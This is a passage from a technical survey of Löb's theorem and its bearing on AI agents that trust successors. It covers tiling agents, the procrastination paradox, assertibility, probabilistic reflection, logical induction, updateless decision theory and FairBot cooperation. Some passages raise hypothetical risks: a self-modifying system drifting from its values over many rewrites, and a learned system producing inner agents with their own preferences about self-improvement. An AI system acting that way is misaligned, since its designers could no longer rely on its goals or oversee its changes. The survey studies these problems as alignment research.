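Herreshoff's theories have another defect, which matters more for an agent than a mistaken opinion about set theory. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, the agent might reason that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that waiting again still leads to a press. The button gets pressed either way, so the agent may as well wait. It reasons the same way at every step, so the button is never pressed.

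The W theories make the reasoning exact. Let Pₙ be the sentence "an agent presses the button at step n or later". Agent n presses the button at step n unless Wₙ proves Pₙ₊₁.

1. By its code, agent n+1 presses the button unless Wₙ₊₁ proves Pₙ₊₂.
2. Wₙ proves that Wₙ₊₁ is sound. So Wₙ proves that either agent n+1 presses the button or Pₙ₊₂ is true.
3. Pₙ₊₁ follows in both cases, so Wₙ proves Pₙ₊₁.
4. Agent n therefore waits, and the same is true for every n.

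Nobody presses the button, so each Wₙ has proved something false. The same argument applies to any infinite list of theories that extend PA and each prove the next one sound, provided that arithmetic can define the list, as it can for any list a program could follow. It doesn't require ZF or Herreshoff's condition ψ. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky credits Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with a general theorem to this effect. In their version, all such theories have only nonstandard models, so any structure satisfying the axioms contains extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a structure, an agent can press the button at a step that no real sequence of steps reaches.

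So a system can escape Löb's theorem, remain consistent and still lead an agent to abandon its goal. An agent that uses plain ZFC does better. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent takes a default action unless it has a proof that another action is at least as good. If the default is to press, an agent using ZFC can't justify waiting by this argument, so it presses. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox", and that a good repair must not bring the paradox back.

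*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* contains an objection that the paradox is just recursion without a base case, and that the button gets pressed if the universe is finite or the first agent builds in a deadline. The objection is correct about the button. With a deadline at step 100, agent 100 has no later step to rely on, so it presses. Agent 99 can prove that it will, so agent 99 waits, and so do all the agents before it. But the deadline turns an endless task into a finite one, and a finite chain of theories can already handle a finite line of agents. The W theories also remain unsound, so an agent that uses them for other tasks still can't rely on everything they prove.

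A better way out is to let each agent rely on its successor for fewer kinds of statement. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* constructs an endless list of true theories, each of which proves only that the next one is consistent. Consistency is enough for any statement of the form "for every time t, nothing has gone wrong by t", as long as a calculation can check each t. If such a statement is false, some t is a counterexample that the successor's theory can verify, so the theory could prove the statement only if it were inconsistent. The same reasoning applied to the valve, since PA could refute the safety of setting 4.

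"Someone will eventually press the button" does not have this form, because no amount of waiting refutes it. An agent therefore can't use its successor's proof of that sentence as a reason to wait. Fallenstein and Soares found that the restricted form covers more goals than one might expect. Suppose the agent weights its rewards at successive steps by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with each reward between 0 and 1. After ten steps, all later rewards together can add at most 1/1024. The claim "this action is at least as good as the default" then means that, for every pair of times T and T′, the action's rewards up to T, plus the most that could still come after T, are at least the default's rewards up to T′. If the rewards are computable, a calculation can check each pair, so the agent can rely on its successor's proofs of such comparisons.

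A known limit on 2-consistency restricts how much more an agent could safely rely on. A theory is 2-consistent if it proves no false sentence of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, a certain computable condition holds". No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. The button argument shows why, because "someone presses the button" is a sentence of this form. An agent presses when no number codes a certain proof, so the sentence means that there is a step such that, for every number, that number does not code the proof. In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) start from this limit and study whether sequences too complex for a program to list can avoid it, but an agent could not use such a sequence.

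In *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Abram Demski counts parametric polymorphism and the list of consistency-proving theories as ways to avoid the paradox. Parametric polymorphism avoids it because the statement that someone will press the button doesn't mention κ, so P can prove it only if it is true. Both repairs work for agents whose goals have a suitable form, but in 2014 Fallenstein and Soares still described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

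People have also disputed whether constructions like these matter for systems that do not reason by proof. One reviewer of MIRI's research, in reviews published by the grant maker Open Philanthropy, summarised MIRI's position as the belief that obstacles to proof will also obstruct practical, robust reasoners. MIRI replied that this didn't quite capture its view. Fallenstein and Soares offer some support for a weaker claim, since the procrastination paradox also affected a system by Christiano and others that used probabilities instead of proofs.

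### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver, whose machine M could not act on its assistant's report, keeps the agent's theory sound by changing what the agent needs to prove. He adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. Write ■A for "A is assertible", to keep it apart from □A, "A has a formal proof". The main axioms are:

- A → ■A, for every A, which he calls capture.
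- ■(A → B) → (■A → ■B).
- ■(A or B) holds exactly when ■A or ■B holds, and similarly for "and".
- ■∀n A(n) holds exactly when ■A(n) holds for every n.

Weaver leaves out the axiom ■A → A because adopting it would mean endorsing all justifications, including any that had used the axiom itself. He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "A or not A" for sentences that contain ■. To see why he needs both precautions, let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L held, capture would make it assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. With the axiom ■L → L, we could infer that L is not assertible, which is L itself, so the system would be inconsistent. If we could assume "■L or not ■L", we could derive that a contradiction is assertible.

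Weaver adds one more axiom, stating that all the others are assertible. The system can then prove □A → ■A for every A, meaning that everything it proves is assertible. The argument goes through an arbitrary proof line by line, and it works because the axioms are assertible and each rule of inference preserves assertibility. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the system never proves □A → A. Weaver also proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence and never proves that such a sentence is assertible.

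Under what Weaver calls the box rule, ■A permits any action that A permits. When the assistant reports a proof of A, M infers □A, then ■A, and acts. If M has proved "A, or A is provable", it gets ■A from capture in the first case and from □A → ■A in the second. If M has proved that A(n) is provable for every n, it can infer ■A(n) for every n and then ■∀n A(n). The rule does not let M remove provability claims from inside a conditional, so it also avoids the danger of ignoring boxes everywhere.

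Weaver says that this does not yet deal with a successor that acts for itself. The parent can prove from the successor's code only that whatever the successor does leads to ■G, and the box rule, like the simpler rule for □, can't be applied to a ■ in the middle of a sentence.

His first suggestion is to let the successor search for proofs and report them, but leave all action to the parent, which has the box rule. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. The solution is sound and designers could follow it, but it does not address the original problem of how to hand over decisions that the parent will not be around to check.

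Weaver's other suggestion uses a count of ■ symbols to let the successor act. The parent may act if it proves that its action leads to G with κ₁ copies of ■ in front. The successor needs κ₂ copies, the next agent κ₃, and so on. The axioms state only that κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on without end. When the parent reasons about the successor, it gets G with κ₂ + 1 copies, which is the κ₁ copies its rule requires. All the agents reason in the same system. If κ₁ were 100, the copies would run out after 100 generations, and no other ordinary numbers satisfy all the axioms at once either. But every finite set of these axioms is satisfiable, so the whole set is consistent.

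This is the same weakness as in Herreshoff's list of theories, and Weaver acknowledges it. He finds that both 2013 constructions have a "nonstandard flavor", admits that his own is nonstandard too, and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem fundamentally. By his account, then, assertibility settles the puzzles about when an agent may act on a proof it has not seen, but the acting successor still needs a formal device that is hard to interpret.

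### Giving up introspection

Ahrenbach tries to remove one of the conditions behind Löb's theorem. If Kφ means "the agent knows φ", then D1 becomes the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and D3 becomes what philosophers call positive introspection, the principle that if the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ.

S4, which Jaakko Hintikka used for knowledge, includes the counterparts of D1, D2 and D3 as well as the truth axiom, Kφ → φ. Since the agent knows every theorem, it knows Kφ → φ, and Löb's theorem then gives Kφ for every φ. By the truth axiom, every φ is then true, which is a contradiction. S5 also implies positive introspection, so it leads to the same contradiction.

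KD45 has no truth axiom for belief, but it has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction (⊥). So "if the agent believes ⊥, then ⊥" is a theorem, and the agent believes it. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent believes ⊥, which contradicts the axiom.

Ahrenbach proposes two replacement systems. Both drop positive introspection and negative introspection, the axiom that an agent that does not know φ knows that it doesn't. They keep the truth axiom for knowledge and the consistency axiom for belief. One system requires that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it fails to know φ, while the other requires only that such an agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach calls the systems Löb-safe and gives a small model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief.

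Blocking Löb's theorem is not enough if the agent can still reason about self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach says it should. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know δ".

1. By the truth axiom, if the agent knows δ, then δ is true, and so the agent does not know δ.
2. Hence the agent does not know δ.
3. This is what δ asserts, so δ is a theorem.
4. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows δ, which contradicts line 2.

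Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. It needs only the truth axiom and the rule that the agent knows every theorem, and does not use introspection. Both of Ahrenbach's systems keep that axiom and that rule. Ahrenbach's model contains no sentence like δ, so it does not show that the systems remain consistent once such sentences are present.

A proof-based agent could not adopt the remedy, because D3 is a fact about PA that designers can't remove by choosing another axiom. Ahrenbach asks how to describe the knowledge and belief of a rational person, and he presents his systems as a complement to work on agents that use provability. He argues that the box of GL does not describe a rational human dealing with the external world. GL avoids the collapse because it lacks both the truth axiom and the axiom that rules out believing contradictions, but most people would accept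 both axioms about their own knowledge and beliefs.

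## Trust in a successor when beliefs come in degrees

A person in the position of the valve's owner would think that the theory T is almost certainly consistent and build the successor without a proof. If a program could reason the same way, the Löbian obstacle would be a limit on formal proof, and agents that act on probabilities might avoid it. By 2013 researchers were arguing about whether that made the obstacle unimportant.

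### Whether safe self-modification needs proofs

Jacob Steinhardt and Benja Fallenstein debated the obstacle in detail in the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, a 2013 post by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. Steinhardt, a graduate student who had worked on program verification, doubted that it deserved so much attention, and Fallenstein defended the work.

Steinhardt pointed out that people predict their own future behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AI systems would be different. Fallenstein replied that ordinary human reasoning is not reliable enough, and gave the example of a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become far more intelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the emulation to end up with different values, stop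 working, or give up after realising how much confidence each change required. Formal proof was the only method Fallenstein knew that could provide that confidence for most of the changes.

If each of a billion changes has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about a thousand will fail. To keep the chance of any failure near 1%, the risk per change must be about one in a hundred billion.

Steinhardt also argued from program analysis, where researchers routinely prove facts about complicated programs even though no algorithm can do so for every program. An AI can choose modifications that are easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces, diagram every possible transition between them, and examine the diagram. Or it could require each modification to come with a proof of safety.

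Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work starts from the second proposal. Checking the first rewrite in detail would teach us little about the millionth, whose design neither the programmers nor the first AI would understand. We would want to argue that the millionth version is safe because its predecessor accepts only changes it has proved safe. This argument requires inferring "safe" from "provably safe", and the first AI would have to be able to make it too. Steinhardt wanted a concrete case in which the difficulty arises. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, because nobody could write down a real self-improving AI.

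Paul Christiano took a position between them. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the significance of Christiano's result on probabilistic logic. But he thought no existing formal framework captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality"; people reason this way, but that does not explain how they do it.

Fallenstein's case for near-certainty is convincing for a system that would rewrite itself a billion times. But an agent can get most of its confidence from proofs and still act on probabilities. Suppose the parent puts the chance that T is unsound at one in a trillion. If T is sound, every change with a proof of safety is safe, so the parent takes this risk once rather than a billion times. This works only if a program can have beliefs about the reliability of its own beliefs without contradicting itself.

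### A small margin of error about oneself

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities faces a version of the liar paradox. Let D be the sentence "the agent's probability for D is below 30%". If the agent assigns 30% to D and knows this exactly, it knows that D is false and should assign it 0%, but assigning 0% would make D true.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a way out in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Let P(φ) be the probability that the agent in fact assigns to φ, and let ℙ be the symbol for P in the agent's own language. Their reflection principle is that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

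if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < ℙ(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

The agent is therefore certain of any open interval that contains its probability, however narrow, but it need not be certain of the exact value. This makes D harmless:

1. Suppose P(D) is 20%. The agent is certain that its probability lies between 10% and 30%, so it is certain of D, and P(D) should be 100%.
2. Suppose P(D) is 40%. The agent is certain that its probability lies between 35% and 45%, so it is certain that D is false, and P(D) should be 0%.
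3. Suppose P(D) is exactly 30%. The agent is certain that its probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, and likewise for every narrower interval around 30%. It can give a 30% chance to being slightly under and a 70% chance to not being under, so P(D) is 30%, as supposed.

A fixed-point theorem shows that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. The proof does not construct this assignment, so it does not provide a program an agent could run. A commenter on the post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also objected that the theorem does not show the assignment to be definable in the agent's language, and that without definability the reflection principles "lack teeth". This objection matters for trust in a successor because the parent has to connect the symbol ℙ with the program the successor will run.

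Stuart Armstrong observed the same year that Löb's theorem fails for beliefs of this kind, and Demski and colleagues start from his observation. A probabilistic counterpart of the theorem would be that an agent certain of "if my probability for φ is at least 99%, then φ" is also certain of φ. Let φ be 0 = 1.

1. The agent is certain that 0 is not 1.
2. It knows that its probabilities for a sentence and for the sentence's negation add up to 1. So it is certain that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 99%.
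3. A conditional with a false first half is true. So the agent is certain that if its probability for 0 = 1 is at least 99%, then 0 = 1.

The agent meets the condition of the supposed theorem and still rejects 0 = 1. PA cannot do the same, because it cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's proof does not carry over to probabilities, because it fails at the counterpart of D3, the condition that whatever is provable is provably provable. The probabilistic version uses a sentence L equivalent to "if my probability for L is at least 99%, then φ". To use L, the agent must be certain that its probability for L is at least 99%. Because of the margin, it can only be certain of this if its actual probability is slightly higher, say 99.1%. The proof therefore establishes only "if my probability for L is at least 99.1%, then φ", which is weaker than L, so it cannot conclude L. The margin can be as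 small as we like, but if it were zero, the proof would work.

Löb's proof that Henkin's sentence is provable does not carry over either. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to find a similar theorem for "this sentence is probably true". Let H be "the agent's probability for H is above 50%". If P(H) is 100%, the reflection principle makes the agent certain that H is true, and if P(H) is 0%, it makes the agent certain that H is false. Both values are stable, so reflection alone does not determine P(H).

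Escaping Löb's theorem does not by itself give the agent good reasons to trust its successor, and Christiano's system still runs into the procrastination paradox.

### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to sentences in a way that a program can compute. Levine describes it as a market in sentences. On day n the inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence it is considering, while a slow process reveals more theorems. By definition, no trader that runs in polynomial time and limits its possible losses can make unlimited profits from these prices.

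The inductor also sets prices for sentences about its own later prices. Let φₙ be the sentence it considers on day n, let f(n) be some later day, and let pₙ be a probability. Write Pₙ and Eₙ for the inductor's prices and expectations on day n. The self-trust theorem is:

Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ))

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is 0 if the later price is not above pₙ, 1 if it is above pₙ by at least a small amount δₙ, and rises steadily in between. ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows. An efficient program must be able to list the φₙ and δₙ. The pₙ must depend continuously on the market's prices, in a way that such a program can compute. Finally, f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n).

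When the last expectation is not too small, dividing both sides by it gives a bound on a conditional belief. For example, conditional on later pricing a sentence above 90%, the inductor now gives that sentence a probability of at least about 90%. It can do so without knowing what it will learn in the meantime, as the Vingean principle demands. The gradual rise of Ind serves the same purpose as Christiano's small margin, since a sharp cut-off would bring back sentences like D.

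The theorem describes the long run and gives no time by which the trust begins. Demski and colleagues note that early prices can be almost anything, and that an inductor may be certain of something and wrong a finite number of times. A builder deciding whether to approve one successor needs to know about that successor, and the theorem doesn't establish whether all the errors have already happened. It also covers only a single inductor's later prices, and not actions, goals, or a second program that the first has written.

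Researchers still use logical sentences in this work largely for convenience. The main reason, according to a document on MIRI's research that Open Philanthropy published, is the "large body of theory and machinery" that already exists for handling them. Researchers can describe uncertainty about what programs will do by writing claims about the programs in a formal language and reasoning about those claims probabilistically.

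The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, studies an alternative that relies less on logic, called heuristic estimators. These programs estimate a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof, and revise the estimate when given another argument. ARC remarked in 2022 that obstructions like Löb's theorem do not seem to apply to them, which is encouraging but is not a tiling result.

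### A tiling result for expected utility

Demski and colleagues consider agents that make choices and can modify themselves. In their definition, one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given some set of possible modifications. A design tiles if an agent at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones. The parent only has to expect no gain from modifying its successor, rather than prove that everything the successor does leads to G.

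An agent in the model has a policy, which assigns an action to each observation it might make, and its memory counts as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond in a certain way to other observations. Each self-modification is paired with a harmless action that looks the same from outside. For a robot that can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, the harmless action is pretending to use the iron.

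Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The counterfactual mugging thought experiment shows why an ordinary agent might want to modify itself. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates its beliefs sees only a loss of $10 and refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore modify itself to pay on heads if it could. A UDT agent evaluates each action with the beliefs it had at the start, so it pays without modifying itself.

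In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy with self-modifications if expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. The proof takes a few lines, because a policy can use each self-modification's double instead, choose the responses the modification would have forced, and behave the same outwardly. But this doesn't resemble trust, since one calculation has already fixed every later action, which also breaks the Vingean principle.

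UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and remains uncertain about the others, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter offers an agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and offers the buttons again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5 and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent assigns probability q to its other choice being green, pressing green has an expected payoff of $10q and pressing red has one of $5(1 − q). It presses red whenever q is below ⅓, and an agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself.

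Every tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to rule out such traps. The simplest theorem assumes that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good one action at a time. Demski and colleagues, who proved it, reject it as unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself comes directly from that assumption rather than from reasoning about how it decides.

Their main theorem does better. Suppose an agent acts in the morning and again in the evening, and could spend the morning rewiring itself to take a particular evening action. The theorem has five assumptions:

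- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and it cannot force another self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Rewiring for a given evening action has the same expected utility as pretending to rewire and taking that evening action anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the pair of morning and evening actions with the highest expected utility. If the agent supposes only that its evening action will be the one from the best pair, whichever that is, its best morning action has at least as high an expected utility as the best pair itself.
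- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the evening action that is best on its own is also the one from the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, though it may not know which action that is.

The proof compares rewiring with the best ordinary morning action:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and then taking the chosen evening action.
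2. That is a pair of actions whose first member is not a self-modification, so it is worth no more than the best such pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary morning action on the supposition that the evening action will be the one from the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace this supposition with "the evening action will be the one that is best on its own".
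5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain of that, so it can drop the supposition. What remains is the value of the best ordinary morning action.

Rewiring is therefore never strictly better than the best ordinary action, and the agent can conclude this without predicting what it will do in the evening.

### The assumption that replaces reflection

Faith in Joint Argmax replaces the reflection principle that the proof-based parent needed. In the third line of the new proof, it lets the agent infer from "my later self will choose whatever its procedure picks out as best" that "the result will be as good as if I had chosen the best action now".

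A chess example shows how demanding Faith in Joint Argmax is. Suppose an agent thinks that playing move A in the evening gives it an 80% chance of winning, and no other move looks better. It has not finished comparing the moves, so it does not know that its procedure will select A. Because it is worried about that procedure, it gives itself only a 70% chance of winning if it plays "whichever move comes out best". It would then do better to rewire itself to play A. Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this case by requiring the second estimate to be at least as high as the first.

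Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The agent need not know which action it will take later, but it must either know the value of that action or overestimate it, as if a player knew how good the next move would be before finding it. They say this almost violates the Vingean principle.

Löb's theorem does not undermine the assumption, because the assumption compares two expectations and the agent never proves a general statement about its own proofs. In that sense, the obstacle is specific to formal proof. But the theorem based on this assumption takes the agent's trust in its own procedure as given and derives the rest from it. It also covers only decisions that share one utility function and one set of initial beliefs, so it does not establish whether a parent should trust a successor that knows more and weighs evidence differently.

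The assumptions also put one expectation inside another, which requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues suggest using Christiano's framework to make this rigorous, but note that no feasible computer could run it. Logical induction is computable, but it fits UDT badly because UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's are nearly arbitrary.

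They illustrate the behavior they want with another coin. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. A good UDT agent would treat the results of its own thinking the same way, using them unless it had a reason not to. Nobody yet knows how to define this, because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer.

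In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed treating the inductor's complete list of prices as the observation, with extra rules for sentences too large for the market to price. These rules still leave out something important, because they permit an inductor that is certain its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions of this kind would give a more realistic tiling theorem.

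### Allowing the agent to misjudge itself

An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption to let the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε. The proof uses the assumption only once, and the steps before and after it do not enlarge the error, so the conclusion weakens by exactly ε. The chess player undervalued its later choice by 10 percentage points, so no rewiring can look more than 10 points better than its best ordinary action.

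The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions, its average error tends to zero, though large errors may still occur as long as they become rare enough. The manuscript handles mistakes about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure similarly and adds them to the total.

The further conditions are substantial, and one is that the agent's morning choice carries no information about its evening choice. Without this condition, an agent can reject a morning action that is better whichever evening action follows. Suppose morning action x yields 0.9 if the evening action is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while y yields 0.8 or 0.1. If the agent believes that the bad evening action will follow x and the good one will follow y, it expects 0.2 from x and 0.8 from y, so it chooses y.

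The manuscript offers two ways to do without independence. The first requires the morning action that the agent actually takes to be the best one whatever happens in the evening. Tiling then holds, but the agent may settle on a suboptimal policy. In the second, the agent commits to trying every combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening action infinitely often, though less and less frequently. It then learns the value of each combination and needs no assumption about how they compare.

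Exploration of this kind suits an agent that can recover from its mistakes. The valve's owner would have to open the valve to setting 4 repeatedly. The theorem also requires every decision to use the same system of prices, and the manuscript lists as an open problem the case of a successor that runs its own inductor. So the theorem covers an agent that learns not to modify itself, but there is still no comparable result for a parent that builds a separate successor.

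### Leaving one level fixed

Designers might not need tiling if a system's most basic level never changed. A fixed learning algorithm could produce a very capable AI, much as a fixed checker can examine each modification. The algorithm would never have to approve its own replacement, and its designers could try to show from outside that whatever it learns has the properties they want. A reader put this proposal to Demski and asked whether the Löbian obstacle was really central.

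Demski answered that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He expects probabilistic results to be strong enough, and he thinks it better to establish safety properties of a whole system than to prove a safety condition for every action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

But he was not convinced that a fixed algorithm avoids the need for tiling. If designers do not understand what the algorithm learns, they cannot rule out that it produces agents inside the system with their own preferences about self-improvement. Knowing what the algorithm eventually converges to would not be enough, because an interesting learning system would take too long to converge. The reader replied that good guarantees about the whole system would already imply that such inner agents are too limited to improve themselves. That may be right, but nobody has such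 guarantees for a system whose learned parts its designers do not understand.

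## Cooperation by proof: FairBot and PrudentBot

Because of Löb's theorem, a parent program cannot obtain the general proof it needs to approve its successor. But when two programs read each other's code before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same theorem can provide a proof that lets them cooperate. Economists already knew a cruder way for programs to cooperate in this game, and the proof-based programs fix its main weakness.

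### CliqueBot and program equilibrium

The program now called CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard proposed it independently in the 1980s. McAfee wrote it as a formula of recursion theory and Howard wrote it in BASIC, according to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014). In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz expressed the idea in game-theoretic terms as program equilibrium. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could have earned more by submitting a different program against the other's.

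Two CliqueBots are in program equilibrium. So are two copies of DefectBot, which defects against everyone, because no program scores more than 1 against it. Access to source code therefore allows cooperation at equilibrium but does not guarantee it.

CliqueBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects in the same match. But it defects against a copy of itself that differs only in a comment. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, limited to programs that would cooperate with the extended version. Designers would then have to anticipate one another, and the extended CliqueBot would still defect against any program missing from its list.

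### Two FairBots

FairBot looks at what its opponent does instead of how its code is written. Let [X(Y) = C] be the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and let D stand for defection. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C]. The diagonal lemma allows the rule to mention FairBot's own code, and PA can prove from that code that

[FairBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FairBot) = C]

When X is FairBot itself, both sides contain the same sentence, so "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to its own provability, like the sentence Henkin asked about in 1952. This seems to allow two outcomes. Either a proof of cooperation exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, or no proof exists, and both defect.

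In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty whether a FairBot with a limit on proof length would cooperate with a copy of itself. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% predicted that the proof search would fail and the program would defect. The usual reasoning is that a proof of cooperation would have to show that the opponent finds a proof, which would have to show that the first program finds a proof, and so on without end.

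Let φ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself, [FairBot(FairBot) = C]. FairBot's rule gives ⊢ □φ → φ, so ⊢ φ by Löb's theorem. The proof needs no endless series of smaller proofs because Löb's sentence ψ, "if ψ is provable, then φ", refers to itself directly.

This version relies on the two players being the same program, which Barasz and colleagues call "a tidy logical accident". Their other proof uses two separate implementations, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. A stands for "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", B stands for "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁", and ∧ means "and".

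1. ⊢ □B → A, from the code of FairBot₁.
2. ⊢ □A → B, from the code of FairBot₂.
3. ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extend it to a proof of either half.
5. ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 4.
6. ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues call this pattern a Löbian circle. Each program's action depends on a proof about the other, and Löb's theorem applies to the two actions together. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised arguments of this kind in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and automated cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

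### What breaks the symmetry

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects otherwise, so a proof can only lead it to cooperate. A proof in PA of mutual defection would have to show that PA does *not* prove cooperation. This would also show that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves every sentence, and PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

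The same argument can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues call their FairBot with a limit on proof length DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other if they have enough room for long proofs. A proof that both defect would make them both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This happens even though CUPOD looks the kinder of the two programs, since it cooperates when its search fails and never defects against an opponent that cooperates in the same match.

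Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two companies might cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well, while each is ready to defect once it can confidently predict that the other will. If they open their records to each other, a prediction of defection could become self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions that expect to become transparent should first change their default to cooperating when they have evidence that the other side will. Two such institutions could sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would contain no means of enforcement and would work only by triggering policies each side already had.

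The analogy holds only if an institution's policies determine its actions as reliably as code determines a program's, and if its inspectors can verify this. Barasz and colleagues thought governments and corporations were more like the programs in their paper than individual people are, but they did not consider the application straightforward.

### Why FairBot is unexploitable

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, X does cooperate in that case, so FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

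Inferring "X cooperates" from "PA proves that X cooperates" requires PA to be sound, not just consistent. For example, suppose a FairBot uses PA with the added axiom □⊥, which states that PA proves a contradiction. This theory is consistent but unsound. The FairBot's opponent is a formula that counts as cooperating exactly when PA proves a contradiction. The theory proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects and the FairBot gets 0.

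This opponent is a formula, not a program that halts. A program that searched for a contradiction up to some fixed length and then stopped would defect, and even the unsound theory could prove this because the program's run is a finite calculation. If the theory is consistent, it could not also prove that the program cooperates. Consistency is therefore enough against opponents that always halt, and it is all that LaVictoire assumed in a 2013 forum post announcing the results.

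Because FairBot can't be exploited, two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A program can earn 3 against FairBot only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens, so no program can earn more than the 2 that another FairBot earns. Slepnev's draft, *Loebian cooperation, version 2*, makes the same argument for programs that search for a proof that both players will make the same move. Any two programs that meet the draft's conditions are in equilibrium, even if their code differs.

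### Different languages and different theories

The Löbian circle uses only the facts that □B → A and □A → B, so it applies to FairBots in different programming languages. The FairBots can also use different theories, provided there is some common theory S with three properties:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- Each FairBot's theory proves everything that S proves.
- S can itself prove that this is so.

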